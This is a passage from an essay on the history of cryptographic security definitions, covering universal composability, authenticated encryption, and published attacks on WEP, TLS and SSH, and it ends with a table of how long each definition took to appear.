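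Beaver had worked briefly with Micali and Rogaway before he became dissatisfied with their approach, which he thought too rigid because it compared each protocol only with a fixed ideal. He defined what it means for one protocol to be as secure as another, with the ideal protocol as only one possible standard. A designer could then get from the real protocol to the ideal one in small steps, each with a simpler proof. He and his rivals presented their definitions at the same conference in 1991, and he urged readers to decide for themselves which was "the more natural, the more concise, and the more powerful".

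Canetti wanted the least restrictive definition that still captured the intuition. He dropped the single-pass rule because it practically ruled out zero-knowledge proofs when adversaries have limited computing power. In some of these proofs, the verifier tosses a coin to choose between two questions. A simulator that doesn't know the secret can prepare an answer to only one of them. If the verifier asks the other, the simulator restarts the verifier from before the question and tries again. Cryptographers call this rewinding, and much of their work on protocols depended on it.

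Canetti also proved a composition theorem. Suppose a large protocol is secure when a trusted party carries out certain subtasks. It then remains secure if the parties replace the trusted party with a secure protocol for each subtask, provided that only one of these smaller protocols runs at a time. Researchers had thought that such a theorem required the extra strictness of Micali and Rogaway's definition, but Canetti showed that it didn't.

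The strictness mattered once smaller protocols had to run together. Dodis and Micali, in *Parallel Reducibility for Information-Theoretically Secure Computation*, considered two players who toss a coin by each picking a random bit, exchanging the bits simultaneously and taking the XOR. The exchange consists of two subtasks, one for each player's bit, and the obvious protocol for each is to send the bit. This is secure under the definitions of Goldwasser and Levin, of Beaver and of Canetti. But whoever sends last can decide the result by choosing a bit after seeing the other player's. Sending both bits in the same round doesn't help, because these models let a cheater read a round's incoming messages before sending its own.

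The obvious protocol does not satisfy Micali and Rogaway's definition, which requires the input to be fixed before it is revealed, because a single message both fixes and reveals the bit. Dodis and Micali proved that protocols satisfying a slightly modified version of the definition can run in parallel. They did not conclude that everyone should use the definition, since the others may be simpler and work equally well for protocols that never run in parallel.

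Better definitions also made it possible to prove the original theorems properly. In 2000 Canetti wrote that most of the well-known general protocols had never had a rigorous security proof. The one exception he named was the 1987 result, for which Goldreich had recently made a detailed proof available. Gilad Asharov and Yehuda Lindell published a full proof for Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson's protocol in 2011. They added a step to its multiplication method that seemed necessary when between a quarter and a third of the parties cheat. The theorem was right, but for 23 years people had relied on a protocol whose published description was incomplete.

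### Running more than one protocol at once

A scheme that is secure when used alone may not be secure when used alongside others. *GNUC* (Hofheinz and Shoup, 2011) gives the example of plain RSA with the public exponent 3. Suppose someone sends the message 50 to three people whose public moduli are 55, 391 and 1,189. Each ciphertext is the remainder when 50³ = 125,000 is divided by the recipient's modulus, so the three ciphertexts are 40, 271 and 155. Only one number smaller than the product of the moduli, which is about 25.6 million, leaves those three remainders. An eavesdropper can use a standard method to find that number, 125,000, and then take its ordinary cube root to recover the message. The same method works with moduli of any size.

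Protocols that exchange several messages are even more vulnerable, because an attacker can use one session to answer questions in another. In Lowe's attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol, Ivan did this by passing Alice's messages to Bob. Satisfying Canetti's 2000 definition does not rule out such attacks, since some natural protocols satisfy it but become insecure when just two copies run at the same time.

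Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, considered two responses. One was to write the surrounding protocols into each definition, but the definitions would keep growing and would cover only the situations somebody had thought of. The other, which he preferred, was to analyse a single copy of a protocol under a condition strong enough to guarantee its security in any setting.

His condition adds another algorithm, the environment E, which represents everything outside the protocol, including other protocols, their attackers and human users. E chooses the parties' inputs and sees their outputs. It can also talk to the adversary at any point while the protocol is running. At the end it outputs a bit as its guess about whether it has been dealing with the real protocol and A or with the ideal process and S. A protocol π is universally composable, or UC-secure, if for every A there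 is an S such that, for every efficient E,

|Pr[E outputs 1 with π and A] − Pr[E outputs 1 with the ideal process and S]|

is negligible.

If the environment saw only inputs and outputs, the new definition would be equivalent to Canetti's 2000 definition. It is much stronger because S must also keep up a convincing exchange with E throughout the protocol, without rewinding E or taking back anything it has told it. In 2000 Canetti had let simulators rewind so that protocols could use zero-knowledge proofs. A year later he had to rule out rewinding E, because an attacker on a network may be talking to people whom nobody can restart.

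In return he got a much stronger composition theorem. If π is UC-secure for some task, any larger protocol that relies on a trusted party for that task can use π instead, even when many copies of π run at once alongside unrelated protocols. Designers can therefore analyse each part separately. Hofheinz and Shoup, who criticise the framework in detail, still call a UC proof a "standard litmus test" for complex multiparty protocols.

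### What universal composability ruled out

The new condition was so strong that some basic tasks could not meet it. The clearest case is commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Alice commits to a bit that Bob can't see, and she can later reveal it but not change it. In the ideal process, she gives the bit to the trusted party, which at first tells Bob only that she has committed, and later reveals the bit to him when she asks.

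In 2001 Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved that two parties can't carry out a bit commitment with UC security using only the messages they exchange. Suppose Alice cheats. The simulator S has to give the trusted party a bit when she commits, so it must work out her bit from the messages she has sent. It can't rewind her, and it has only the information an honest Bob would have. But if S can work out the bit this way, a cheating Bob can run the same program on an honest Alice's commitment and learn her bit, so the commitment doesn't hide it.

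Cryptographers avoid this problem with trusted setup, such as a random string that everyone accepts as honestly chosen. In the ideal process S chooses the string, so it can plant a trapdoor that lets it read commitments. Bob has no such trapdoor in the real protocol. In 2002 Canetti, Lindell, Rafail Ostrovsky and Amit Sahai showed that with such a string, parties can carry out almost any task with UC security even if most of them cheat. Parties with secure channels don't need the string if they know that most of them are honest. All other parties must trust someone to choose it, although the original aim was to avoid trusting anyone.

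Later work proved that any protocol that stays secure alongside arbitrary others, as judged by comparison with an ideal process, must satisfy a close variant of UC security. Canetti's definition was therefore not simply too strict, and designers who wanted that guarantee had to accept the need for setup.

### Repairs and rival frameworks

The definition also has to specify what an "efficient" machine is, which turned out to be surprisingly difficult. For a program that runs alone, cryptographers limit the running time to a polynomial in the length of its input. But interacting machines keep receiving new input, so this limit keeps rising. If two machines answer every message with one twice as long, each does only a modest amount of work relative to the length of the message it has just received, but after 100 exchanges the messages are 2¹⁰⁰ times as long as the first.

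Canetti changed his notion of polynomial time several times because earlier versions were incompatible with common protocols or proofs. Hofheinz and Shoup explain that by 2005 a machine's running time depended on the length of its inputs minus the length of the inputs it passed to its subroutines. This limited the total running time, but users had to pad inputs with extra symbols to give the subroutines enough time. An ideal auction, which needs only the bids, would have to accept padding whose length depended on the protocol that replaced it.

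Hofheinz and Shoup also found a counterexample to the composition theorem as the 2005 version stated it. One simple protocol passes on a bit b from the adversary, and another passes on 1 − b. Either can securely replace the other, since the simulator only has to flip the bit. A larger protocol uses the first if a secret bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. The theorem implies that replacing the first protocol with the second leaves the larger protocol just as secure. But the simulator must now flip the adversary's bit when the secret is 0 and leave it alone when the secret is 1, and it cannot determine which.

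The definition also let an adversary take over only the part of a party's software that sent secure messages. The adversary could then bid in that party's name while the party still counted as honest under the definition.

Hofheinz and Shoup thought fixing all this inside UC would make it even more complicated, so they built their own framework, GNUC (short for "GNUC's Not UC"). In GNUC, a machine's identity determines which program it runs and where it stands in the hierarchy of subroutines. An adversary can take over a subroutine only if it also takes over everything above it. They stressed that none of their objections exposed a gap in the security proof of an existing protocol.

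Another rival, the IITM model, appeared in 2006 and is named after its "inexhaustible" interactive Turing machines. It stops attackers from using up a machine's allotted time by sending it useless messages, which was possible in Canetti's model at the time. Wikström, in *Simplified Universal Composability Framework*, found Canetti's full framework too general and complex for analysing concrete protocols. His version has a fixed number of parties, and the adversary must choose at the start which of them to control.

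In *Embedding the UC Model into the IITM Model*, Rausch, Küsters and Chevalier attribute the variety of models to researchers who could not express what they needed in existing models, wanted one that was easier to use, or were responding to flaws. A designer who uses a proof from one framework inside another must know that the two are compatible, and Rausch and colleagues worked on that problem by translating UC into IITM.

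Canetti kept revising his own framework too. He posted the preprint of *Universally Composable Security* in December 2000 and the last of its 15 revisions in February 2020. He wrote that the overall spirit and structure had stayed the same, but "many important details have changed".

The revisions did not end the argument. In *Diving Deep Into UC* (2025, published in a cryptography journal in 2026), Chevalier and Sageloli report counterexamples, weaknesses in the proof of the composition theorem, and limitations that make the framework unusable for important classes of protocols. They conclude that "nearly all the fundamental concepts of UC" have flaws. This charge is more serious than that of Hofheinz and Shoup, who considered the problems they found to be artefacts of the technical formulation. Chevalier and Sageloli still keep UC, but rewrite its main concepts while trying to stay as close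 as possible to Canetti's original structure and intent.

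## Encrypted protocols deployed before authenticated encryption was defined

In the 1990s, engineers built and deployed SSL for web traffic (renamed TLS in 1999), SSH for remote login, IPsec for traffic between networks, and WEP for wireless connections. Each protocol had to keep messages secret and let the receiver detect tampering. Cryptographers had defined each of these goals separately by 1997, but they did not define the combination, authenticated encryption, until 2000.

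In *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, Rogaway (2016) recalls that theorists took 15 years to adapt Goldwasser and Micali's definition to encryption with a shared key, mostly for lack of interest. He helped write the adapted definition, and it didn't occur to him that encryption should provide anything except privacy. If somebody had shown him a cipher in the mid-1990s that also guaranteed authenticity, he might have advised them not to call it encryption.

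People often expected encryption to do more than keep messages secret. Katz and Yung (2001), in *Unforgeable Encryption and Chosen Ciphertext Secure Modes of Operation*, describe a login procedure similar to one in Kerberos, an authentication system from MIT. Alice encrypts the current time and sends it to Bob, who returns an encryption of the time plus one to prove that he knows their shared key. Suppose they encrypt by XORing with a pad. If the time is an even number, adding one changes only its last bit, so an impostor can pass the test without knowing the key by flipping the last bit of Alice's ciphertext and sending it back.

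### How to change a WEP message and its checksum

WEP, part of a 1997 standard for wireless networks, included a check for altered messages. The sender computed a 32-bit checksum, appended it to the message, and XORed both with a keystream from the RC4 stream cipher. The receiver decrypted the packet and rejected it if the checksum was wrong.

But the checksum, CRC-32, is meant for catching random errors such as radio interference. It uses no key, and it is linear. If c(M) is the checksum of M, then

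c(M ⊕ D) = c(M) ⊕ c(D).

(The real CRC-32 also adds a fixed constant, which an attacker can easily allow for.)

A smaller checksum of the same kind, which maps four-bit messages to three bits, shows the problem. The checksum is the XOR of one value for each 1 in the message: 101 for the first position, 111 for the second, 110 for the third and 011 for the fourth.

Alice orders 3 items, which is 0011 in binary. An attacker who knows this wants to change the order to 9, or 1001, so he has to flip the first and third bits.

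| | Message | Checksum |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's order | 0011 | 110 ⊕ 011 = 101 |
| Attacker's change | 1010 | 101 ⊕ 110 = 011 |
| XOR of the two | 1001 | 110 |

If the pad is 0110110, Alice sends 0011101 ⊕ 0110110 = 0101011. Without needing the pad or the key, the attacker XORs this with 1010011, his change followed by its checksum, and forwards 1111000. The receiver removes the pad and gets 1001110. This is an order for 9 items with the correct checksum, since 101 ⊕ 011 = 110.

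In 2001, Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner published this attack and several others in *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, and traced them to misapplied cryptographic primitives. An attacker could use the same trick to read messages by changing the destination address inside an encrypted packet, so that the wireless access point would decrypt the packet and forward it to his own computer. WEP also had only 2²⁴ different pads for each key. A busy network sending 1,500-byte packets at 11 megabits per second would use them all in about five hours and then have to repeat them, as the Soviets had done.

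WEP is weak evidence that a missing definition causes failures, because its designers could have avoided its flaw with existing tools. Black (2004) writes in *Authenticated Encryption* that schemes combining encryption with an unkeyed checksum are almost always broken. The first version of SSH, from 1995, had the same flaw and used the same checksum as WEP. SSL, IPsec and the second version of SSH used a keyed check, but their designers still had to decide how to combine it with encryption.

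### Three orders for encryption and authentication

A message authentication code computes a short tag from a message and a shared key. An attacker who has seen the tags of many messages of his choice should still be unable to produce a valid tag for a new one. The three protocols combined tags with encryption in three different ways:

| Protocol | Order | What the sender transmits for message x |
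|---|---|---|
| SSL | Tag, then encrypt | Enc(x, Tag(x)) |
| IPsec | Encrypt, then tag | Enc(x), Tag(Enc(x)) |
| SSH (version 2) | Both side by side | Enc(x), Tag(x) |

In *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, Krawczyk (2001) took this variety as a sign that experts did not agree on the right method.

The SSH method has an obvious weakness, because the definition of a tag doesn't require it to hide the message. A tag that included the first bit of the message could be just as hard to forge. SSL's method can also be insecure, even though it encrypts both the message and its tag. Krawczyk found a cipher with perfect secrecy that becomes insecure when used this way.

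The sender writes each 0 in the message as 00 and each 1 as either 01 or 10, then encrypts the result with a one-time pad. The receiver treats 11 as an error. An attacker intercepts the ciphertext and flips the first two bits. If the message began with a 1, this turns 01 into 10 or the reverse, so the message and its tag are unchanged and the receiver accepts them. If it began with a 0, this turns 00 into 11 and the receiver rejects it. The attacker learns the bit by seeing whether the receiver accepts. If a user sends the same eight-character password every time she logs in, he needs at most 64 attempts to recover it.

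The tag works perfectly here but doesn't protect the password. Krawczyk points out that it can even help the attacker, because a failed tag check usually causes a visible error. The same attack works against SSH's method. With IPsec's method, the receiver checks the tag on the ciphertext before decrypting and rejects every altered ciphertext, so the attacker learns nothing from her reaction.

In *Authenticated Encryption* (2000), Bellare and Namprempre compared the three methods. They assumed only that the encryption hides messages from an adversary who can choose what the sender encrypts, and that nobody can forge tags. Under a slightly stronger condition on the tags, encrypting first is the only method that always gives the strongest form of authenticated encryption. IPsec's designers had therefore chosen the best order, but they also let users leave out the tag. Steven Bellovin had published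 attacks in 1996 on IPsec used without tags.

Krawczyk proved that SSL's method was secure with the two kinds of encryption SSL used, stream ciphers and a way of using block ciphers called CBC. He warned that a small change to the encryption could make the method insecure.

### What authenticated encryption requires

The definition has two conditions. An efficient adversary can have any messages it likes encrypted, and it must have no more than a negligible chance of success at

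- telling which of two equally long messages a ciphertext contains, beyond what it could achieve by guessing
- producing a ciphertext that the receiver accepts but the sender never made.

The adversary satisfies the second condition for a forgery even if it doesn't know what its ciphertext decrypts to. Older ways of using DES did not prevent forgery because, as Katz and Yung noted, any string of the right length decrypts to something, so the receiver accepts it.

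They also proved that a scheme meeting both conditions is secure against chosen-ciphertext attack. If the adversary can almost never make a valid new ciphertext, the reduction can answer every decryption request with "invalid" and will almost never be wrong. Let ε₁ be the largest probability of forgery and ε₂ the largest advantage in telling two messages apart without any decryptions. With q decryption requests, the adversary's advantage is at most

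ε₂ + qε₁.

For example, if ε₁ is 2⁻⁶⁴, a million requests add less than one in ten trillion.

Network engineers soon found that the definition of authenticated encryption didn't cover everything they needed. Every packet has a header containing its address, which routers must be able to read but attackers must not be able to change. Sending the header with its own tag next to an encrypted message isn't enough, because an attacker could attach the header and its tag to a different message.

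Rogaway (2002), in *Authenticated-Encryption with Associated-Data*, says that practitioners had long authenticated unencrypted headers without giving the problem "a definition or even a name". They could simply compute one tag over both the header and the ciphertext. People recognized it as a separate problem only when new, faster schemes combined encryption and authentication so closely that there was no obvious place to put the header.

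In Rogaway's version, encryption takes a key K, a number N that the sender uses only once, a header A and a message M, and produces a ciphertext C. Decryption takes K, N, A and C and returns either M or "invalid". He later combined both conditions into a single game. In the real world, the adversary can use the actual encryption and decryption functions. In the fake world, every encryption request returns random bits and every decryption request returns "invalid". The adversary may not repeat N when encrypting, or ask to decrypt something it has had encrypted. Its advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 in the real world than in the fake one.

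### Sixteen years of attacks on padding

Krawczyk's proof for CBC left out padding. In CBC, the sender divides the message into blocks and XORs each one with the previous ciphertext block before applying the block cipher. The receiver therefore recovers the plaintext block as

Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁,

where D undoes the block cipher. Messages rarely fill a whole number of blocks, so TLS added padding after the tag. The padding could be a single byte 0, two bytes 1 1, three bytes 2 2 2, and so on.

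In 2002 Serge Vaudenay showed how to decrypt messages by finding out whether a server accepts their padding. An attacker who has recorded a ciphertext block C makes up a block R and sends the server R followed by C, so the server decrypts the last block to D(C) ⊕ R. The attacker changes the last byte of R until the server accepts the padding, which probably means the decrypted block ends in 0.

If that happens when R ends in 9C (in hexadecimal), then D(C) ends in 9C. In the original message, the ciphertext block before C ended in F9, so the plaintext byte was 9C ⊕ F9 = 65, which is the code for the letter e. The attacker can then aim for the padding 1 1 to get the next byte to the left. Each byte takes about 128 attempts on average, so a 16-byte block takes about 2,000. The forged messages fail the tag check, but the server checks the padding first. Krawczyk's bit pairs had leaked information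 in a similar way, though no real protocol used them.

TLS encrypted its error messages and closed the connection after each one, which at first seemed to prevent the attack. In 2003 Vaudenay and three colleagues identified padding errors by timing the server's replies, which came sooner when the padding was bad because the server skipped the tag check. Although each error still closed the connection, an email program that logged in every few minutes gave them repeated attempts at the same password.

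The developers of OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS software, responded by computing the tag even when the padding was wrong. That month, Stiglic (2003) pointed out in a mailing list post, *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, that TLS's order of operations was not generically secure and that encrypting before computing the tag had better security proofs, but the TLS designers kept their order.

Krawczyk's proof also assumed that CBC begins each message with an unpredictable block. SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 instead used the last ciphertext block of the previous message, which any eavesdropper could see. In 2006 Gregory Bard described how an attacker who could get text of their choice encrypted might use this to identify a secret with up to about 1,000 likely values. In 2011 Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo used the same weakness in BEAST, an attack that stole the cookies that keep users logged in to websites.

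The repair for Vaudenay's attack left a smaller timing difference, because a server that removes more padding has less data to tag. The TLS 1.2 standard of 2008 described this difference as too small to exploit. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson exploited it in an attack called Lucky Thirteen. An attacker on the same local network as the server needed about eight million sessions to recover one block of plaintext.

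In 2014, three Google researchers published POODLE, an attack on SSL 3.0, which dated from 1996. SSL 3.0 checked only the last byte of the padding, so an attacker could replace a full block of padding with an encrypted block he wanted to read. About once in 256 attempts, the last byte would be right and the server would accept the message, which revealed one byte of the secret. The attack didn't depend on timing, so developers couldn't fix it by making servers respond more uniformly. Most browsers already supported newer versions, but they retried failed connections with older ones, so an attacker could force them to use SSL 3.0 by making connections fail.

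TLS 1.3, published in 2018, was the first version of TLS to allow only authenticated encryption with associated data. In 2016, Rogaway predicted that this change would end the long series of attacks on the part of TLS that protects messages.

### Why the old designs lasted so long

The first version of TLS to require authenticated encryption came 18 years after the definition. Black thought patents had slowed adoption. IBM, Virgil Gligor and Rogaway all filed patent claims on the fast new schemes, and Black wrote that without those claims all of the schemes might have been in common use by 2004. The claims also led researchers, including some of the same people, to design slower schemes without patents. But patents can't explain why TLS kept tagging before encrypting, since its designers could have encrypted first without paying for a patent license, as IPsec's designers had done in the 1990s.

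Compatibility was probably a bigger obstacle. A browser and a server can use a new method only if both support it, and a browser that dropped support for the old methods would have cut its users off from many websites. TLS 1.2 offered authenticated encryption in 2008, but the main browsers did not enable TLS 1.2 by default until 2013 or 2014.

Each attack could also be repaired with less work than redesigning the protocol. Krawczyk may have made a redesign seem less urgent by writing in his paper's abstract that current practical implementations of SSL were safe. After BEAST, many websites switched from CBC to RC4, and in 2013 researchers published new attacks on RC4. So the cycle of attacks and repairs continued for years after cryptographers had a definition that would have let them end it.

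The definition of authenticated encryption helped people designing new systems, but it did much less for systems that millions of people already used. Similarly, if AI systems are widely used before researchers can define alignment, a good definition might be slow to affect them.

### Attacks outside the model

Designers could also apply the theory too literally. *Reconsidering Generic Composition* (Rogaway, Shrimpton and Namprempre, 2013) questioned the usual lesson that encryption must come before authentication, since whether this is true depends on how one defines encryption. Rogaway had found in 2002 that either order worked if the encryption scheme used a new number for each message and the tag was suitably strong. An international standard of 2009 followed the usual lesson and tagged the ciphertext, but left the starting block out of the tag. With CBC, an attacker could therefore alter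 the starting block to flip bits in the first block of the message without invalidating the tag.

SSH had a subtler problem. In 2002 Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Namprempre found flaws in it but proved that slightly modified versions were secure, even though SSH computed the tag and the ciphertext independently. Their model assumed that the receiver gets each ciphertext whole.

SSH software receives data in pieces, and SSH encrypts the length of each packet. The receiver has to decrypt the first block to get the length, then wait for that many bytes before it can check the tag. In 2009 Martin Albrecht, Paterson and Gaven Watson used this to attack SSH with CBC encryption. The attacker takes a block he wants to read and sends it as the start of a new packet. The receiver decrypts it and treats its first 32 bits as a length. The attacker then sends one byte at a time until the receiver reports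 a bad tag, and he works out those 32 bits from the number of bytes he sent. He combines them with ciphertext he has already seen to recover 32 bits of the original message.

The attack succeeded only about once in 260,000 attempts against OpenSSH, the most common version, and each attempt ended the connection. The attack did not contradict the proof, because an adversary in the 2002 model could not deliver part of a packet. Paterson and Watson soon published a model that allowed this, and proved that SSH was secure in that model if it used the block cipher in a different way.

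Such gaps between models and real software are common. *Simple and flexible universal composability* (2020) claims to give the first faithful analysis, in a universally composable setting, of several key exchange protocols exactly as people use them.

### Koblitz and Menezes against Goldreich

In 2006 the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes criticised the whole approach of provable security because they thought the "theorem-proof paradigm of theoretical mathematics" was often of limited relevance to cryptography.

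Koblitz and Menezes gave the example of a signature method that hashes a message and then applies RSA's secret operation. If a forger has seen a billion signatures, the known reduction could convert his attack into a way of breaking RSA, but one about a billion times less likely to succeed, so the proof gives a weak guarantee. Jonathan Katz and Nan Wang had found that adding one random bit to the message before hashing avoids almost all of this loss. Koblitz and Menezes doubted that a single bit could make signatures so much safer, and suspected that both methods were about equally secure and that the difference lay in the proofs.

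Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, called their claims "utterly wrong". He argued that cryptographers only know the version with the extra bit is secure because they have a proof that uses the bit, so they can't assume the version without it is secure too. They could still conjecture that it is, as long as they don't present the conjecture as knowledge.

He argued more broadly that intuition is a poor guide when an adversary is involved, because an attacker acts after the designer has finished and usually does something the designer didn't expect. He thought the big change in the 1980s was in what cryptographers proved, since earlier schemes also had proofs, but their definitions were inadequate. He also defended artificial counterexamples, which Koblitz and Menezes took as a sign that nobody could find a realistic one. Unrestricted chosen-ciphertext attacks had once looked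 artificial too, and later damaged real systems.

Goldreich shared some of their discomfort. He disliked the term "provable security", and he wanted to abolish proofs that treat a public hash function as perfectly random, because people mistook them for evidence about real schemes. (OAEP's proof is of this kind.)

The history of SSL and SSH gives each side some support. In 2002, Vaudenay found a leak in deployed software similar to the one in Krawczyk's bit-pair cipher, which a designer could have dismissed a year earlier as something nobody would use. But Krawczyk's theorem about CBC and the 2002 theorem about SSH were both correct, and attackers still exploited details that the models left out. Relying more on experienced judgement might not have helped, since TLS's designers judged the last timing difference too small to matter.

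## How long each definition took

Cryptographers defined authenticated encryption only after browsers had used flawed versions of it for five years, but they defined some other primitives long before those came into wide use. To compare primitives, we need four dates for each: when somebody first stated the goal or proposed a scheme, when somebody first defined the primitive rigorously, when the definition now in general use appeared, and when the primitive came into wide use. The definitional lag is the time from the first date to the third.

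The dates below are for the first public version, usually a conference paper. Using journal dates could change the measured times, since the journal version of the signature definition came out three and a half years after the conference version.

### Signatures

Diffie and Hellman proposed digital signatures in 1976. In their scheme, the signer applies the secret inverse of a trapdoor function to a message, and anyone can apply the public function to the signature and check that this gives the message.

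The definition now in general use first appeared eight years later, in Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest's *A "Paradoxical" Solution to the Signature Problem* (1984), along with a scheme that met it. In the journal version, *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (1988), they complained that people had called signature schemes "secure" without saying which attacks the schemes were secure against. They ranked the possible attacks by strength. In the strongest, the attacker can get signatures on any messages he likes, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. This is realistic for a notary, who signs more or less whatever people bring in.

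They also ranked the ways to break a scheme, from finding the secret key down to forging a signature on at least one message, even a meaningless one. The definition combines the strongest attack with the weakest break. An attacker who has obtained signatures on some messages must have only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on any other message.

An attacker can forge plain RSA signatures. With N = 77 and the public exponent 7, s is a valid signature on m if s⁷ mod 77 = m. An attacker can pick s = 5 first and calculate 5⁷ mod 77 = 47, which gives him a valid signature on 47. If he wants a signature on 71, he can ask the signer to sign 47 and 31, which gives him the signatures 5 and 3. Since 47 × 31 mod 77 = 71, 5 × 3 = 15 is a valid signature on 71.

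Goldwasser and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier proposals, counting the whole class of trapdoor signatures as one. Ten had known attacks that count as breaks under the new definition. For four, including the Merkle-Hellman knapsack, an attacker who knew only the public key could forge a signature on any message. The exception came from a 1983 paper by Goldwasser, Micali and Yao, which proved security against an attacker who picks all his messages in advance.

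Many cryptographers had thought the new goal was impossible. They expected any proof that forging is as hard as factoring to give attackers a way to break the scheme, as Rabin's had. An attacker who could get signatures on demand could use the signer in place of the forger in the proof, and so factor her modulus. Hugh Williams had made this argument in 1980 (the 1988 paper acknowledges that Rivest had misled him). The new scheme avoids this problem by giving each signer two moduli. The reduction substitutes the number to be factored for one modulus and generates the other itself, so it can answer the forger's requests. The real signer can't replace the forger, because she signs only under her own pair.

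Bellare and Micali's *How To Sign Given Any Trapdoor Function* soon adopted the same definition for a scheme that didn't depend on factoring. Later work has added stronger versions, but the original is still standard.

### Block ciphers

The US government published the design of DES in 1975 and adopted it in 1977. In each of its sixteen rounds, DES splits a block into halves L and R and replaces them with

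R and L ⊕ f(R),

where f is a function that depends on the key. In 1985 Michael Luby and Charles Rackoff asked how many such rounds are needed if the functions f are as good as random. They introduced the test that cryptographers still use for block ciphers, comparison with a random permutation, and proved that three rounds are enough to pass it against an adversary who chooses what to encrypt.

Two Feistel rounds can be distinguished from a random permutation. After two rounds, the left half of the output is L ⊕ f₁(R). If an adversary encrypts two blocks with the same R but different left halves, L and L′, the f₁(R) terms cancel, and the XOR of the outputs' left halves is L ⊕ L′. With 64-bit blocks, a random permutation would do this about once in four billion tries.

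The theorem supports the general structure of DES but does not apply to DES itself, whose functions are fixed tables mixed with a short key. The definition was also asymptotic, but block ciphers rarely have a natural parameter that can grow, as Rogaway notes. Bellare, Joe Kilian and Rogaway gave the concrete version in 1994, and most later work on block ciphers uses it.

### Key exchange

In 1974, Ralph Merkle proposed a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key, for a computer security course at Berkeley. His instructor couldn't understand it, and Merkle dropped the course. Diffie (1988) explains the idea in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*. Alice sends Bob a million puzzles, each of which hides a key and takes about half a million attempts to solve. Bob solves one and uses its key to encrypt a test message, so Alice can find out which key he has. An eavesdropper doesn't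 know which puzzle Bob picked and has to solve about half of them. At ten thousand attempts a second, Bob needs about a minute and the eavesdropper nearly a year.

Diffie and Hellman's 1976 method gives a much larger advantage. Suppose everyone knows the prime 11 and the base 2. Alice picks the secret number 3 and sends 2³ mod 11 = 8. Bob picks the secret number 4 and sends 2⁴ mod 11 = 5. Alice calculates 5³ mod 11, Bob calculates 8⁴ mod 11, and both get the key, 4. When the numbers are large, no one knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find the key from the two messages.

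But an attacker who can replace messages can agree on one key with Alice and another with Bob, so a definition also has to cover who shares the key with whom. Bellare and Rogaway gave the first such definition in 1993. Rogaway became interested in the problem at IBM, where the security staff cared deeply about Kerberos but nobody could tell him what problem it solved. He decided to assume that there was a real one.

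In Bellare and Rogaway's definition of secure key exchange, the adversary controls every message, can learn the keys of other sessions, and has to tell one session's key from a random string. It could win trivially by asking for Bob's copy of Alice's key. To forbid this, the definition must specify which two sessions belong together. In 1993 Bellare and Rogaway matched sessions by comparing their messages. In 1995 they switched to a more abstract rule, which Rogaway regretted almost immediately, and they later adopted explicit session identifiers. Ran Canetti and Hugo Krawczyk also used identifiers in their 2001 definition, and proved that a key meeting it could safely protect later messages. Researchers have since proposed many variants, but 2001 is a reasonable date for the general approach.

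### Garbled circuits

A garbled circuit lets someone run a computation without seeing the values inside it. Each wire has two random tokens, one for true and one for false, and the person evaluating the circuit gets only one of them. For an AND gate, the circuit's author encrypts the correct output token under each of the four pairs of input tokens and shuffles the ciphertexts. The evaluator can decrypt only the ciphertext that matches her two tokens. She gets the output token but doesn't know whether it stands for true or false.

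Andrew Yao described garbled circuits in talks in the early or mid 1980s. Rogaway (2019), in *An Obsession with Definitions*, points out that the 1986 paper usually cited for the method contains no hint of it. Cryptographers used the method in over a thousand papers, and in 2004 Yehuda Lindell and Benny Pinkas wrote a full proof of Yao's two-party protocol. But nobody defined what a garbled circuit itself should achieve until Bellare, Viet Tung Hoang and Rogaway did in 2012. Rogaway thinks people had seen garbled circuits as a tool for solving other problems, and the tool didn't seem to need a definition.

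The 2012 definition treats garbling as splitting a function f into three parts: e encodes the input, F computes on the encoded input, and d decodes the result. Someone who has F, the encoded input and d should learn only the output and some agreed information about f, such as the size of its circuit. Using this definition, the three researchers and their colleagues designed a method that takes about 7.5 nanoseconds per gate. They also found false claims in earlier papers, which had assumed that ordinary garbling was secure against an adversary who decides during the protocol which parties to corrupt.

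### Secure messaging

In 2004 Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and Eric Brewer proposed Off-the-Record Messaging. They wanted old messages to stay secret even if somebody later stole a user's keys, and they didn't want a message to prove to outsiders who had written it. Trevor Perrin and Moxie Marlinspike developed the method behind the Signal app in 2013. It derives a new key for each message and deletes the old one, which protects past messages. When the other person replies, it also mixes in a new Diffie-Hellman exchange, which soon shuts out an attacker who has copied the keys.

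WhatsApp finished switching its billion users to Signal's protocol in April 2016. Later that year, Katriel Cohn-Gordon, Cas Cremers and three colleagues published the first full security definition and proof for the protocol's key agreement, and found no major flaws. Another group had analysed part of an earlier version in 2014. Joël Alwen, Sandro Coretti and Yevgeniy Dodis gave a more modular definition in 2019, though several alternatives exist.

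### Eight lags and their median

Netscape put SSL into its browser in 1995, which brought public-key encryption, signatures, key exchange and a rough form of authenticated encryption into wide use together. Multiparty computation had its first large practical use in 2008, when about 1,200 Danish farmers traded sugar beet contracts by secure auction. It is still far less common than the tools in SSL.

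| Primitive | Goal or first scheme | First rigorous definition | Definition in general use | Wide deployment | Years to first definition | Definitional lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 1982, Goldwasser and Micali | 1991, Rackoff and Simon | 1995, SSL | 6 | 15 |
| Signatures | 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 1984, Goldwasser and colleagues | 1984, the same | 1995, SSL | 8 | 8 |
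| Block ciphers | 1975, DES proposal | 1985, Luby and Rackoff | 1994, Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway | 1977, DES standard | 10 | 19 |
| Key exchange | 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 1993, Bellare and Rogaway | 2001, Canetti and Krawczyk | 1995, SSL | 17 | 25 |
| Multiparty computation | 1982, Yao | 1990, Goldwasser and Levin | 2001, Canetti | Not yet | 8 | 19 |
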